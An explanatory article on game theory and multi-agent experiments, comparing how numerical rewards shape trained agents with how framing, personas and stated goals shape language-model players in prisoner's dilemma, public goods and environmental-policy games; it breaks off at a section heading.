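# Prompts in place of rewards in games between language-model agents

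## How do rewards set behaviour in trained agents, and what takes their place in prompted ones?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several agents act in a shared environment and each learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers often borrow games from economics and social psychology because these games make it easy to see whether the agents cooperate or exploit one another. Designers influence behaviour mainly through the reward, since agents that earn points for different things learn to play differently.

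Large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, now play many of the same games without being trained to play them. The model reads a description of the game and writes down a move. It receives no reward, but its play often changes when someone rewords the description, even if every payoff stays the same. Whether such rewording amounts to a change of reward is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some game theory.

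### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. A common version uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both players pursue only their own payoff, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

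Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium is stable but can still be bad for every player, as this one is.

If the same two players meet repeatedly, with some chance of another round after each one, defecting every time is still an equilibrium, but others become possible. For example, a player might cooperate until the opponent first defects and then defect for good. Against that strategy, a defection gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no expected benefit if the chance of another round is at least one half.

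The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to defect but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the conditions for two players. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (3 against 1 above), cooperating with a defector (3 against 0), and taking turns at exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5). Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect, greed and fear, both of which are present in the prisoner's dilemma. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one, and fear when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one.

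The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In a four-player example, each player has 10 coins and may put any number into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all four. Each coin contributed returns only half a coin to its contributor, so each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody contributes and each player ends with 10 coins. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15.

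### Payoff, reward and utility

Payoffs, rewards and utilities are different quantities in these games, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A payoff is the number the rules assign a player for an outcome, such as the 5 in the table. A reward is the numerical signal a learning algorithm uses to update an agent. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, judging by its choices.

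*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes from social psychology a distinction between a game's "given matrix", which holds the payoffs under the rules, and its "effective matrix", which holds the outcomes as a player values them. The two can differ when a player gives the other player's payoff a weight w between 0 and 1 (its altruism weight) and its own payoff the remainder. Facing a cooperator, this player values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5(1 − w). Facing a defector, it values cooperation at 5w and defection at 1. Once w passes 0.4, cooperation is the better choice in both situations, so the player has no temptation to defect even though the given matrix is still a prisoner's dilemma.

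In a trained agent, the designer can write such values directly into the reward. Q-learning, a standard method, shows how they then reach the agent's behaviour. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that action a will bring in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects its estimate:

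Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new situation. The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates half the time, the action an agent learns depends on how its reward is defined. If the reward is the agent's own payoff, its estimate for defecting settles near 3 (the average of 5 and 1) and its estimate for cooperating near 1.5 (the average of 3 and 0), so it learns to defect. If the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating brings 6 or 5 and defecting brings 5 or 2. The estimates then settle near 5.5 for cooperating and 3.5 for defecting,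 so the agent learns to cooperate. The payoff table is the same in both cases. Only the reward used in the update differs, and the agent can learn from it without a description of the game.

### What a change of reward did in three experiments

An early demonstration used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each paddle to a separate Q-learning network that saw only the screen. A player that let the ball past always received −1. The reward for the player who had put it past varied between runs, from +1, the ordinary competitive game, down to −1, where both players lose whenever the ball goes out. After training they counted how often the paddles hit the ball before someone lost it, and how many frames passed before the next serve:

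| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

As the reward for scoring fell, the agents shifted from competing to cooperating to keep the ball in play. Rallies first became slightly shorter, then abruptly became far longer somewhere between −0.5 and −0.75. Rally length varied widely at the cooperative end (a standard deviation above 500) because only some rallies reached a nearly endless pattern in which both paddles stay at the upper edge of the field and send the ball straight across.

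The reward meant to produce long rallies also produced stalling, as the last column of the table shows. Once scoring brought no positive reward, a ball in play could only lose the agents points, so they learned not to serve. The game then restarted when a random action launched the ball, which takes a little over 400 frames on average.

Leibo and colleagues studied a game closer to a real social dilemma. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no direct reward. Leibo and colleagues kept these rewards fixed and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long removed agents stayed out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removals were long than when apples were plentiful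 and removals were short.

Strictly, this is a change in the environment, not the reward, but it shows why the two are hard to separate. The reward made apples worth collecting, and the supply of apples determined whether removing a rival was a good way to get them. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones and tabulated their rewards, most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. Agents whose learning settings gave more weight to the future were also more aggressive, probably because firing helps only later, when the rival is gone. A second game, Wolfpack, in which two hunters chase prey, did vary the reward itself. A larger bonus for catching the prey together led to more joint captures.

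McKee and colleagues put concern for others into the reward. Their measure was an angle. Plot an agent's own reward along the horizontal axis and the average reward of the rest of its group along the vertical. An angle of 0° then means that everything goes to the agent, 45° that it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° that everything goes to the others. Psychologists call a person's preferred angle their social value orientation. McKee and colleagues assigned one to each agent and trained it on

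U = r − w · |preferred angle − observed angle|

where r is the reward from the game and w sets how much a deviation from the preferred angle costs (a different w from the altruism weight). The paper calls U a utility, but it is the signal that updates the agent, and so a reward in the strict sense.

The agents played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, they collect apples that grow back only if some nearby apples remain on the patch. In Cleanup, a spatial public goods game, apples grow only while someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups drawn from populations of purely selfish agents (0°) earned a mean collective return of 587.6 in HarvestPatch and −9.9 in Cleanup. The returns were 665.9 and 1.1 at 45°, and 1552.7 and 563.8 at 90°.

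The reward changed behaviour a lot, though mostly at the altruistic end. This may be partly because McKee and colleagues searched for the value of w that served altruistic agents best in each game, then used it for the others too. The altruists succeeded but shared unequally. In HarvestPatch their equality score, where 1 means equal shares, was 0.29, against 0.90 for the selfish agents. Every altruist preferred that others receive the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, and a small minority specialised in doing so. In Cleanup, a mixed population with an average angle of 75° did far better than the uniform altruists, with a return of 1938.5 and an equality score of 0.87. In two mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher angles acted more generously, but overall somewhat less so than their assigned angles would imply.

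A reward also lets the learner choose how to get it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams played hide-and-seek for a reward that depended on little more than who was in sight. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes and the seekers learned to break into them with ramps, although neither team was rewarded for using objects.

In all of these experiments, reward shapes behaviour gradually, through an external update rule applied over millions of steps. The agents start with no notion of rivalry or fairness, and the behaviour they learn depends on the environment and the learning method as well as on the reward values.

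### A player that reads its payoffs

A prompted agent is a language model that plays from written instructions. Its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, stay fixed throughout the game. The model was trained beforehand on large amounts of text, then on examples and feedback meant to make it a useful assistant, but this training need not have included the game.

The experimenter typically writes a prompt that explains the rules, lists the possible moves and gives the payoffs in words or in a table. A small program passes this text to the model. The model computes the probability of each possible next fragment of text given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The result may be just "A" or several paragraphs of reasoning that end in "A". The program extracts the move and combines it with the other player's to calculate the payoffs.

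In a repeated game, the program then has to write each round's result into the next prompt, because the model does not carry anything over by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as, in principle, a function without memory that turns a prompt into an answer. An agent that seems to punish a defection from the previous round is responding to a line of text that reports the defection. The agent can adapt within a game in this way, but not if the program leaves that line out.

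A payoff of 5 raised the Q-learner's estimate, but the prompted agent reads it as text, alongside the name of the game, the labels of the moves and whatever else the designer has written, and every part of that text can affect the answer. The model also has tendencies from its earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, suspected that the prisoner's dilemma was in the models' training data, so they took its name out of the prompt and relabelled the moves A and B, a precaution that a Pong agent would not require. They also found that models initially tend to cooperate and that training them by reward in such games pushes them towards defection, so the earlier tendencies and the reward can favour opposite moves.

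*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested rewards given only as text in the games Gathering and Cleanup. Language models with fixed weights wrote a program to steer ten agents, then revised it three times. Every prompt included the instruction to maximise the average reward per agent. In one condition, the model read only that average after each attempt. In the other, it also read scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, presented as information and not as targets. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the extra scores raised the total reward per time step in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75 but made almost no difference in Gathering (4.58 and 4.59).

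The Cleanup figures rest on three runs per condition, and their ranges overlap. The models also wrote code for players instead of choosing the moves themselves. Still, the instruction was identical in both conditions, and Gallego offers a likely reason for the gain. A low reward in Cleanup can mean too few cleaners or too many, and the added scores help to distinguish the two cases. On this account, the text improved the model's understanding of the situation without changing its goal. Because a prompt can change play in this way, a study that records only the change in play cannot show whether the prompt changed the model's understanding or its goal.

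Designers of prompted agents can vary three main things without changing the payoffs. The first is framing, which is the name, story or wording used to present the game. The same payoff table can describe two firms setting prices or two neighbours sharing a well. The second is the persona, an instruction about who the model is or what character it has, such as a ruthless trader or a generous colleague. The third is a stated goal, an instruction about what to pursue, such as the model's own total payoff or the welfare of the pair.

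A stated goal is the part of a prompt that looks most like a reward. "Maximise the sum of both players' points" has the same content as the summed reward that made the Q-learner cooperate. A persona resembles the angles used by McKee and colleagues more loosely, since "generous" is not a number. Framing has no obvious counterpart in any of the MARL experiments, whose agents had no story to read.

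It is unclear whether framing, persona and stated goals affect a prompted agent's behaviour in the way that reward does in training, even when the prompt's wording resembles a reward. A reward orders the possible outcomes, and a learner trained on it adjusts its behaviour when the payoffs or the environment change. If a prompt does something similar, the choices it produces should fit one consistent set of values over outcomes, and those values should predict what the model does in a game it has not yet played. A prompt might instead produce a stock response, such as cooperation for friends and defection for traders, regardless of the payoffs. The two would look the same in a single prisoner's dilemma. Theorists have also proved which terms can be added to a reward without changing the best behaviour, but it is far from clear that any such guarantee could hold for a sentence in a prompt.

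## How far do the name and story of a game change cooperation when the payoffs stay the same?

The name of a game alone can change how much people cooperate. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, in one experiment with American college students and in another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. They called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. Players cooperated significantly more under the Community name. Both in the first round and overall, the name had a far larger effect than expected by the people who had tried to predict each player's behavior. Players' reputations did not help to tell cooperators from defectors.

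A friendly name can raise cooperation a good deal, but other experiments with people show that it does not always do so. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* cites two more experiments that found higher cooperation under a "community" label than under a "Wall Street" or "stock market" one. But Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, found that contributions to a three-player public goods game were higher under a neutral label than when it was called a "community experiment". Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, also found lower contributions under the Community name when players were called "first mover" and "second mover".

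### Four games, five stories

Lorè and Heydari brought the question to language models in a study that appeared in 2024. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, all of them now several generations old, and changed the whole story around the game instead of only its name. Each model played four two-player games. In all four, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but the best reply to the other player differs:

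| Game | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
| Prisoner's delight | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A player that cares only about its own payoff should always defect in the first game and always cooperate in the last. In the other two, its best move depends on what it expects the other player to do.

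Lorè and Heydari combined each game with each of five stories: a summit between two national leaders, a meeting between the chief executives of two firms, a conference where two industry leaders commit to environmental rules, a talk between colleagues competing for one promotion, and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. They ran every combination 300 times per model, so each model made 6,000 choices.

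Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of the five stories off the published charts. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of runs in which the model cooperated in the business meeting, and the second is the percentage among friends:

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
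| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Prisoner's delight | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

Changing the framing of the prisoner's dilemma, but not its payoffs, took GPT-4 from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate changed nearly as much.

Lorè and Heydari compared the effects of games and stories by fitting a regression to each model's choices and measuring how much each game and each story improved the fit, averaged over all combinations of the other variables. For GPT-3.5, the five stories ranked first through fifth, so the story mattered more than the structure of the game. For GPT-4, the games mostly ranked above the stories, although the story about friends came second. For LLaMa-2, games and stories alternated in the ranking, with games somewhat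 higher on average.

GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the story, even though its choice in the prisoner's dilemma flipped completely when the story changed. The regression covers all five stories, and GPT-4 played much the same way in most of them, usually cooperating in stag hunt and prisoner's delight and defecting in the other two games. Only the story about friends broke this pattern. The story mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, because its choices moved by about 20 percentage points between the two stories in the table and even less between games.

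GPT-3.5 was also bad at these games. In prisoner's delight, where cooperating is best for everyone, it cooperated in only 19% of the business runs. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasoning, one of its answers treated 2 points as more than 3. GPT-4 often mistook other games for the prisoner's dilemma. LLaMa-2 was the best of the three at telling the games apart, and in three of the five stories it played all four games differently, but it also made mistakes about the payoffs. Some of the influence of context may therefore have come from weak arithmetic, because a model that cannot work out which move earns more points has little besides the story on which to base its choice.

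### Turning the shift into a score

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used these rates to propose a general measure they call strategic robustness. Two framings are payoff-equivalent if their moves and payoffs are the same apart from the labels. A model is robust if it chooses each move at the same rate under all such framings.

To measure this, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's distributions over moves in the two framings. They divide it by its maximum, log 2, and subtract the result from 1. A model that plays identically in both framings scores 1, and a model that always defects in one framing and always cooperates in the other scores 0. With more than two framings, the score uses the pair with the largest divergence.

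Moderate shifts in cooperation lower the score only slightly. Applied to the rates in the table, the formula gives GPT-4 about 0.05 in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected. But GPT-3.5 scores about 0.94 in the same game, even though its cooperation rate more than tripled.

Across the three models and four games, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report a pooled robustness of 0.783 and a rise in cooperation of 0.307, or about 31 percentage points, from the business story to the friends story. Both figures deliberately understate the effect because the team shrank every shift by 30%, to test whether the conclusion would survive errors in reading the rates from charts. The 30% is not an estimate of those errors. Without the shrinkage, the average rise is about 44 points and the robustness is about 0.69.

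Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models. Their 7,200 decisions are a subset of Lorè and Heydari's, so the two studies count as one piece of evidence. They chose to compare these two stories because the pair resembles the community and market labels in the human experiments. That choice is reasonable, but one of the two is the story that stood out most from the rest, so the average effect of swapping one story for another would probably be smaller than 0.307.

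A model can be robust and still play badly, as they acknowledge. One that ignored both the payoffs and the story and always made the same move would score 1. GPT-3.5 had the highest robustness of the three because it rarely cooperated under either story, even in the game where it should have.

### When the better payoff requires doing wrong

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models in MoralSim, an environment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game. Each game has a neutral version and three versions where defecting means doing something unethical. In one of these, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, two rival companies choose between a safe production process and a cheaper one that harms the environment.

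In the third scenario, two competing developers of language models each decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If both respect privacy, they split the market evenly. If only one violates it, that company takes 75% of the new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and the number of new users that month drops to 60, which the companies share. The agent receives no instruction about what to pursue.

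Backmann and colleagues tested nine models on two games, with four versions of each. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and a low payoff either could or could not end the game early. They ran each of the resulting 32 conditions five times. The table gives average cooperation as a percentage. In the public goods game, this is the share of its money that the agent contributed.

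| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the game's story made defecting wrong, and every model earned less as a result. The increase in cooperation ranged from 8 to 48 points. The two models that cooperated least, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning can't fully explain their low cooperation, because o3-mini is also a reasoning model and cooperated about as much as Llama 3.3, which is not.

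Cooperation also varied between the stories, with most models cooperating most under the contract and least in the case about privacy. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players may explain this, because the contract binds two partners while the other stories involve competitors, and they note the similarity to Lorè and Heydari's result. The explanation is plausible but hard to isolate here, because the contract story also differs from the others in two more ways. It contains an explicit promise, and its only victim is the other player.

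For four of the models, Backmann and colleagues estimated how much each factor helped to predict cooperation. Adding up their figures for the three moral stories gives a rough share for context, which can stand beside the share for the choice of game:

| Model | Moral stories | Choice of game | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 53% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% | 22% |
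| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 28% | 37% |

The threat of early termination accounts for the rest, though its share for Llama is slightly negative because of noise. These are shares of the variation the statistical model could predict, which for Llama was only about a quarter of the total. They are not directly comparable with Lorè and Heydari's rankings, because both games in MoralSim are dilemmas in which a player gains by defecting. Still, the pattern has not become consistent as models improved. GPT-4o responded mainly to the story, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded more to what its opponent had done.

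Backmann and colleagues tested whether rewording alone could produce such differences. They wrote three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two conditions and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by 1.8 percentage points on average. The check was small, but it suggests that the stories' content matters much more than their phrasing.

All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. They differ so much from one another that current models may not resemble any one of them.

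### Thousands of stories instead of a handful

In *Framing the Game* (2025), Robinson and Burden had a language model write the stories, because a few hand-written ones could be misleading if each had its own quirks. They gave Llama 3.3 the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma (the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0) and varied the topic, the relationship between the characters, and whether the setting was real or imaginary. It wrote 100 stories for each combination, about 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose whether to cooperate in each story.

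Relationships again affected cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. The figures for Llama were 54%, 49% and 40%. These differences are much smaller than GPT-4's jump from 0 to 99%, which suggests that the friends in the earlier experiment were an extreme case.

Cooperation also varied with the story's topic. Llama cooperated in 75% of the stories about twenty-first-century global politics but in only 26% of those about sport. For GPT-4o the rates were 70% and 50%. Robinson and Burden speculate that stories about present-day politics often involve idealistic joint projects, and that training with human feedback may have taught the models to favour such projects.

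Whether the setting was real or imaginary made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average cooperation rate, which was 59% in both cases. But among allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in real settings and 37% in imaginary ones. Someone who tested only a few stories could have concluded that the setting was decisive or that it was irrelevant, depending on which stories they picked.

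Even so, a simple statistical model given only the topic, the relationship, the setting and the order of the two options predicted between 70% and 74% of the choices correctly. Using the full text of the stories improved on this only a little. Most of what can be predicted from a story therefore comes from its broad features, which supports generalising from hand-written examples as long as they cover enough combinations of those features.

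With such varied stories, nothing guarantees that the payoffs were the same for the models that read them, even though they were the same in the instructions to the story writer. Robinson and Burden told the writer not to mention the payoffs, so that the models would respond to the situation and not to a familiar table. The stories therefore describe outcomes only in words. In their published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank must each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both are strict, they achieve "a moderate level of success". If only one is flexible, it gets a short-term boost to its reputation or influence. It is not obvious that the boost is worth more than the success, and if it isn't, the story is not a prisoner's dilemma.

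### Is a changed choice a mistake?

A story can contain real information that the payoff table leaves out. Friends, for example, usually expect to meet again and care how things turn out for each other. A player who treats a friend differently from a rival may therefore be responding sensibly to the story rather than overlooking the payoffs.

A game's name alone can give players information about what others will do. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe a game in which two players each get 9 if both choose *a* and 7 if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets 0 and the other gets 8. Choosing *a* is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 7/8 likely to choose it too. If the organiser calls this "the let's-get-9 game", both players have a reason to expect *a*, whereas the name "the let's-get-7 game" gives them a reason to expect *b*. *Social framing effects*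 (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence that labels affect people through their expectations rather than their values. It found that the effect of a label disappeared when only one player controlled her own move.

This defence works for stag hunt, which has the same structure as Dufwenberg and colleagues' example, but not for the games where the behaviour of Lorè and Heydari's models changed most. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so trusting a friend gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate. In snowdrift, a self-interested player who trusts the other to cooperate should defect. Yet in these two games the story about friends raised cooperation by 79 to 99 percentage points for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

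Lorè and Heydari set up a single encounter and told the model to maximise its gains, so a continuing relationship could not justify cooperating as it can in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When asked to explain why it cooperated with a friend, GPT-4 argued that a one-time event was a reason to cooperate, since there would be no later chance to adjust. Lorè and Heydari warn that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice. Whatever its reasons, GPT-4 failed to follow its instructions on their ordinary reading, although a player that also valued the friend's payoff might reasonably cooperate.

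The objection is much stronger against reading MoralSim as a test of consistency. Its moral versions contain a signed contract, or harm to users or the environment, and none of these appears in the players' payoffs. The agents also had no instruction to maximise anything. An agent that gives up some profit to keep a promise is responding to a relevant difference between the stories. If anything, Qwen3's behaviour is more worrying because it barely changed, yet a robustness score would rank Qwen3 above GPT-4o for that reason.

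For the generated stories, the answer depends on what the models thought the payoffs were. Robinson and Burden found that models often recognised the underlying game, and that their choices varied just as much in the stories they explicitly identified as a prisoner's dilemma. This counts against the idea that the models merely misread the payoffs. They may still have cared about the allies in the story, or expected to need them again even though Robinson and Burden had told them to disregard future consequences.

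A stricter test changes only the connotations of the moves and keeps the relationship and the stakes fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) does this by replacing "defect" with "exploit" while keeping the same points and ten rounds.

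## Does an assigned persona outweigh the payoffs an agent is shown?

Unlike a story, which describes the player's situation, a persona describes the player, so it can conflict directly with the payoffs. For example, a prompt might cast the model as an environmental activist but list higher payoffs for staying silent. In game theory, the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so the persona should make no difference. But a prompted agent receives both as text, and the prompt may not specify which takes priority.

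In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) set personas against payoffs in a game about environmental policy and concluded that the persona outweighs the payoffs. Play changed a great deal between their conditions, but the conditions differed in more than the persona.

### Four stakeholders and a payoff table

The game has four players: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or not, and the citizen can buy cheap products or support green ones. Manoranjan and Gaikwad call the outcome a Green Transition if all four take the environmentally friendly option and a Tragedy of the Commons if none does. The other 14 combinations are mixtures.

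They built 53 scenarios, each with its own payoffs and a matching story. In 41 of them (the green scenarios), the Green Transition is a Nash equilibrium and the Tragedy is not. In the other 12 (the tragedy scenarios), it is the other way round. In one tragedy scenario, about a debt crisis, the industrialist gets at least 9.5 points for polluting and at most 3 for producing cleanly, whatever the others do.

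Agents played with or without a persona, and either saw a table of payoffs for all 16 outcomes or had to work out the incentives from the story. The industrialist's persona prefers profit but worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation, and the activist's persona organises pressure for ambitious climate action. In each run, one model played all four roles through separate prompts, and each scenario had five runs per condition. The four models were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights.

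The table gives the percentage of runs in the tragedy scenarios that ended in a Nash equilibrium, out of 60 per cell:

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios, even when they were shown the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. Only the two Qwen models reached equilibria often, and only without personas and with visible payoffs. The 60 runs repeat the same 12 scenarios five times, with little randomness in the models' output, so they amount to fewer than 60 independent observations. Even so, a jump from 0 to 90% is too large to be noise.

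Showing the payoff table changed what agents with personas chose, even though the rate at which all four reached an equilibrium was 0%. When the payoffs were hidden, all four agents chose the green option in 28% to 58% of these runs, depending on the model. They never did so with any model when the payoffs were visible.

An equilibrium requires every agent to play a best reply, so an activist that campaigned regardless of the payoffs could keep the equilibrium rate at zero even if the other three agents followed the payoff table. In one published example, a Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14 as its reason. Counting best replies separately for each role would better measure whether the persona outweighs the payoffs, because it would show how often the agent in each role followed the payoffs.

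Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that practically all the equilibria reached with personas were Green Transitions. This follows almost automatically from the table, because agents with personas reached hardly any equilibria in the tragedy scenarios, and the Tragedy was not an equilibrium in the other scenarios.

In the green scenarios, removing personas and showing payoffs had the opposite effect on the equilibrium rate. These percentages are out of 205 runs per cell:

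| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

Showing payoffs to Qwen-32B agents without a persona caused the largest fall in the rate, from 96.1% to 16.6%. Removing the persona lowered the rate from 74.6% to 16.6% when payoffs were visible, but raised it slightly when they were hidden.

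Manoranjan and Gaikwad explain both tables by saying that agents without personas respond more to the payoffs. That fits the Qwen models in the tragedy scenarios, but it is an odd explanation for the green scenarios. The payoffs there also support an equilibrium, yet all four models reached equilibrium less often once they saw the payoffs without a persona, and Qwen-32B failed to reach it in most runs. A scenario may have several equilibria, and four agents that cannot communicate may aim for different ones. The models may also have misread the payoff table, which has 64 numbers and which Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge could be demanding.

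Qwen-32B may instead have leaned towards polluting and buying cheap whenever it was told to play strategically and given a payoff table, regardless of the payoffs. That habit would produce many equilibria in the tragedy scenarios and few in the green ones, which matches the data. If so, removing the persona changed the model's default response without making it respond to the payoffs.

### What changed along with the persona

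The agents without personas also received different instructions. Their prompt described them as players in a strategic game and told them to choose based on the payoff information. It then told them, for each option, to pick a best response to the others' expected actions, with the words "Nash equilibrium" in brackets. The prompt for agents with personas, as printed, contains none of this.

The comparison therefore removes a persona and adds a goal at the same time, and the goal is the same outcome that the experiment measures. The 90% might reflect the missing persona, the added goal or both. The description of the design adds to the uncertainty, because it says that agents who saw the payoffs were also told to identify a Nash equilibrium. If that included the agents with personas, their failure to reach one would be stronger evidence for the persona's influence.

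A cleaner test would keep the persona and add the goal. One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's alternative prompts did this by telling agents to maximise their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. But they used the alternative prompts to measure sensitivity to wording. They report that seven versions of the persona prompt led to between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average, so the wording of a persona evidently matters. We cannot tell from these averages whether the instruction to maximise payoff brought the agents back to the equilibrium.

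Another feature of the design could make the effect of identity look too small. The agents without personas kept their role names, such as "activist", and saw the same descriptions of the options. Clean production was still described as accepting lower short-term margins, and not campaigning as saving resources for a better moment. An agent can infer a good deal about who it is supposed to be from such details.

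In the tragedy scenarios, changing the prompt made it less common for all four agents to choose green, even when the payoffs were hidden. The share of runs with this outcome fell from 45% to 27% for Llama and from 58% to 22% for Mistral, with smaller falls for the Qwen models. The personas probably pushed the agents towards green choices, although the new instruction could account for part of the fall.

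The content of the personas may not have caused that push. The industrialist's persona prefers profit, yet a Qwen-7B agent with that persona chose clean production in a severe economic crisis. It explained that its role required it to balance profit against sustainability and corporate responsibility, but the persona mentions only public scrutiny, not sustainability. The persona may have triggered a socially approved idea of a good industrialist that the model had learned in earlier training.

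### How many of the equilibria were harmful?

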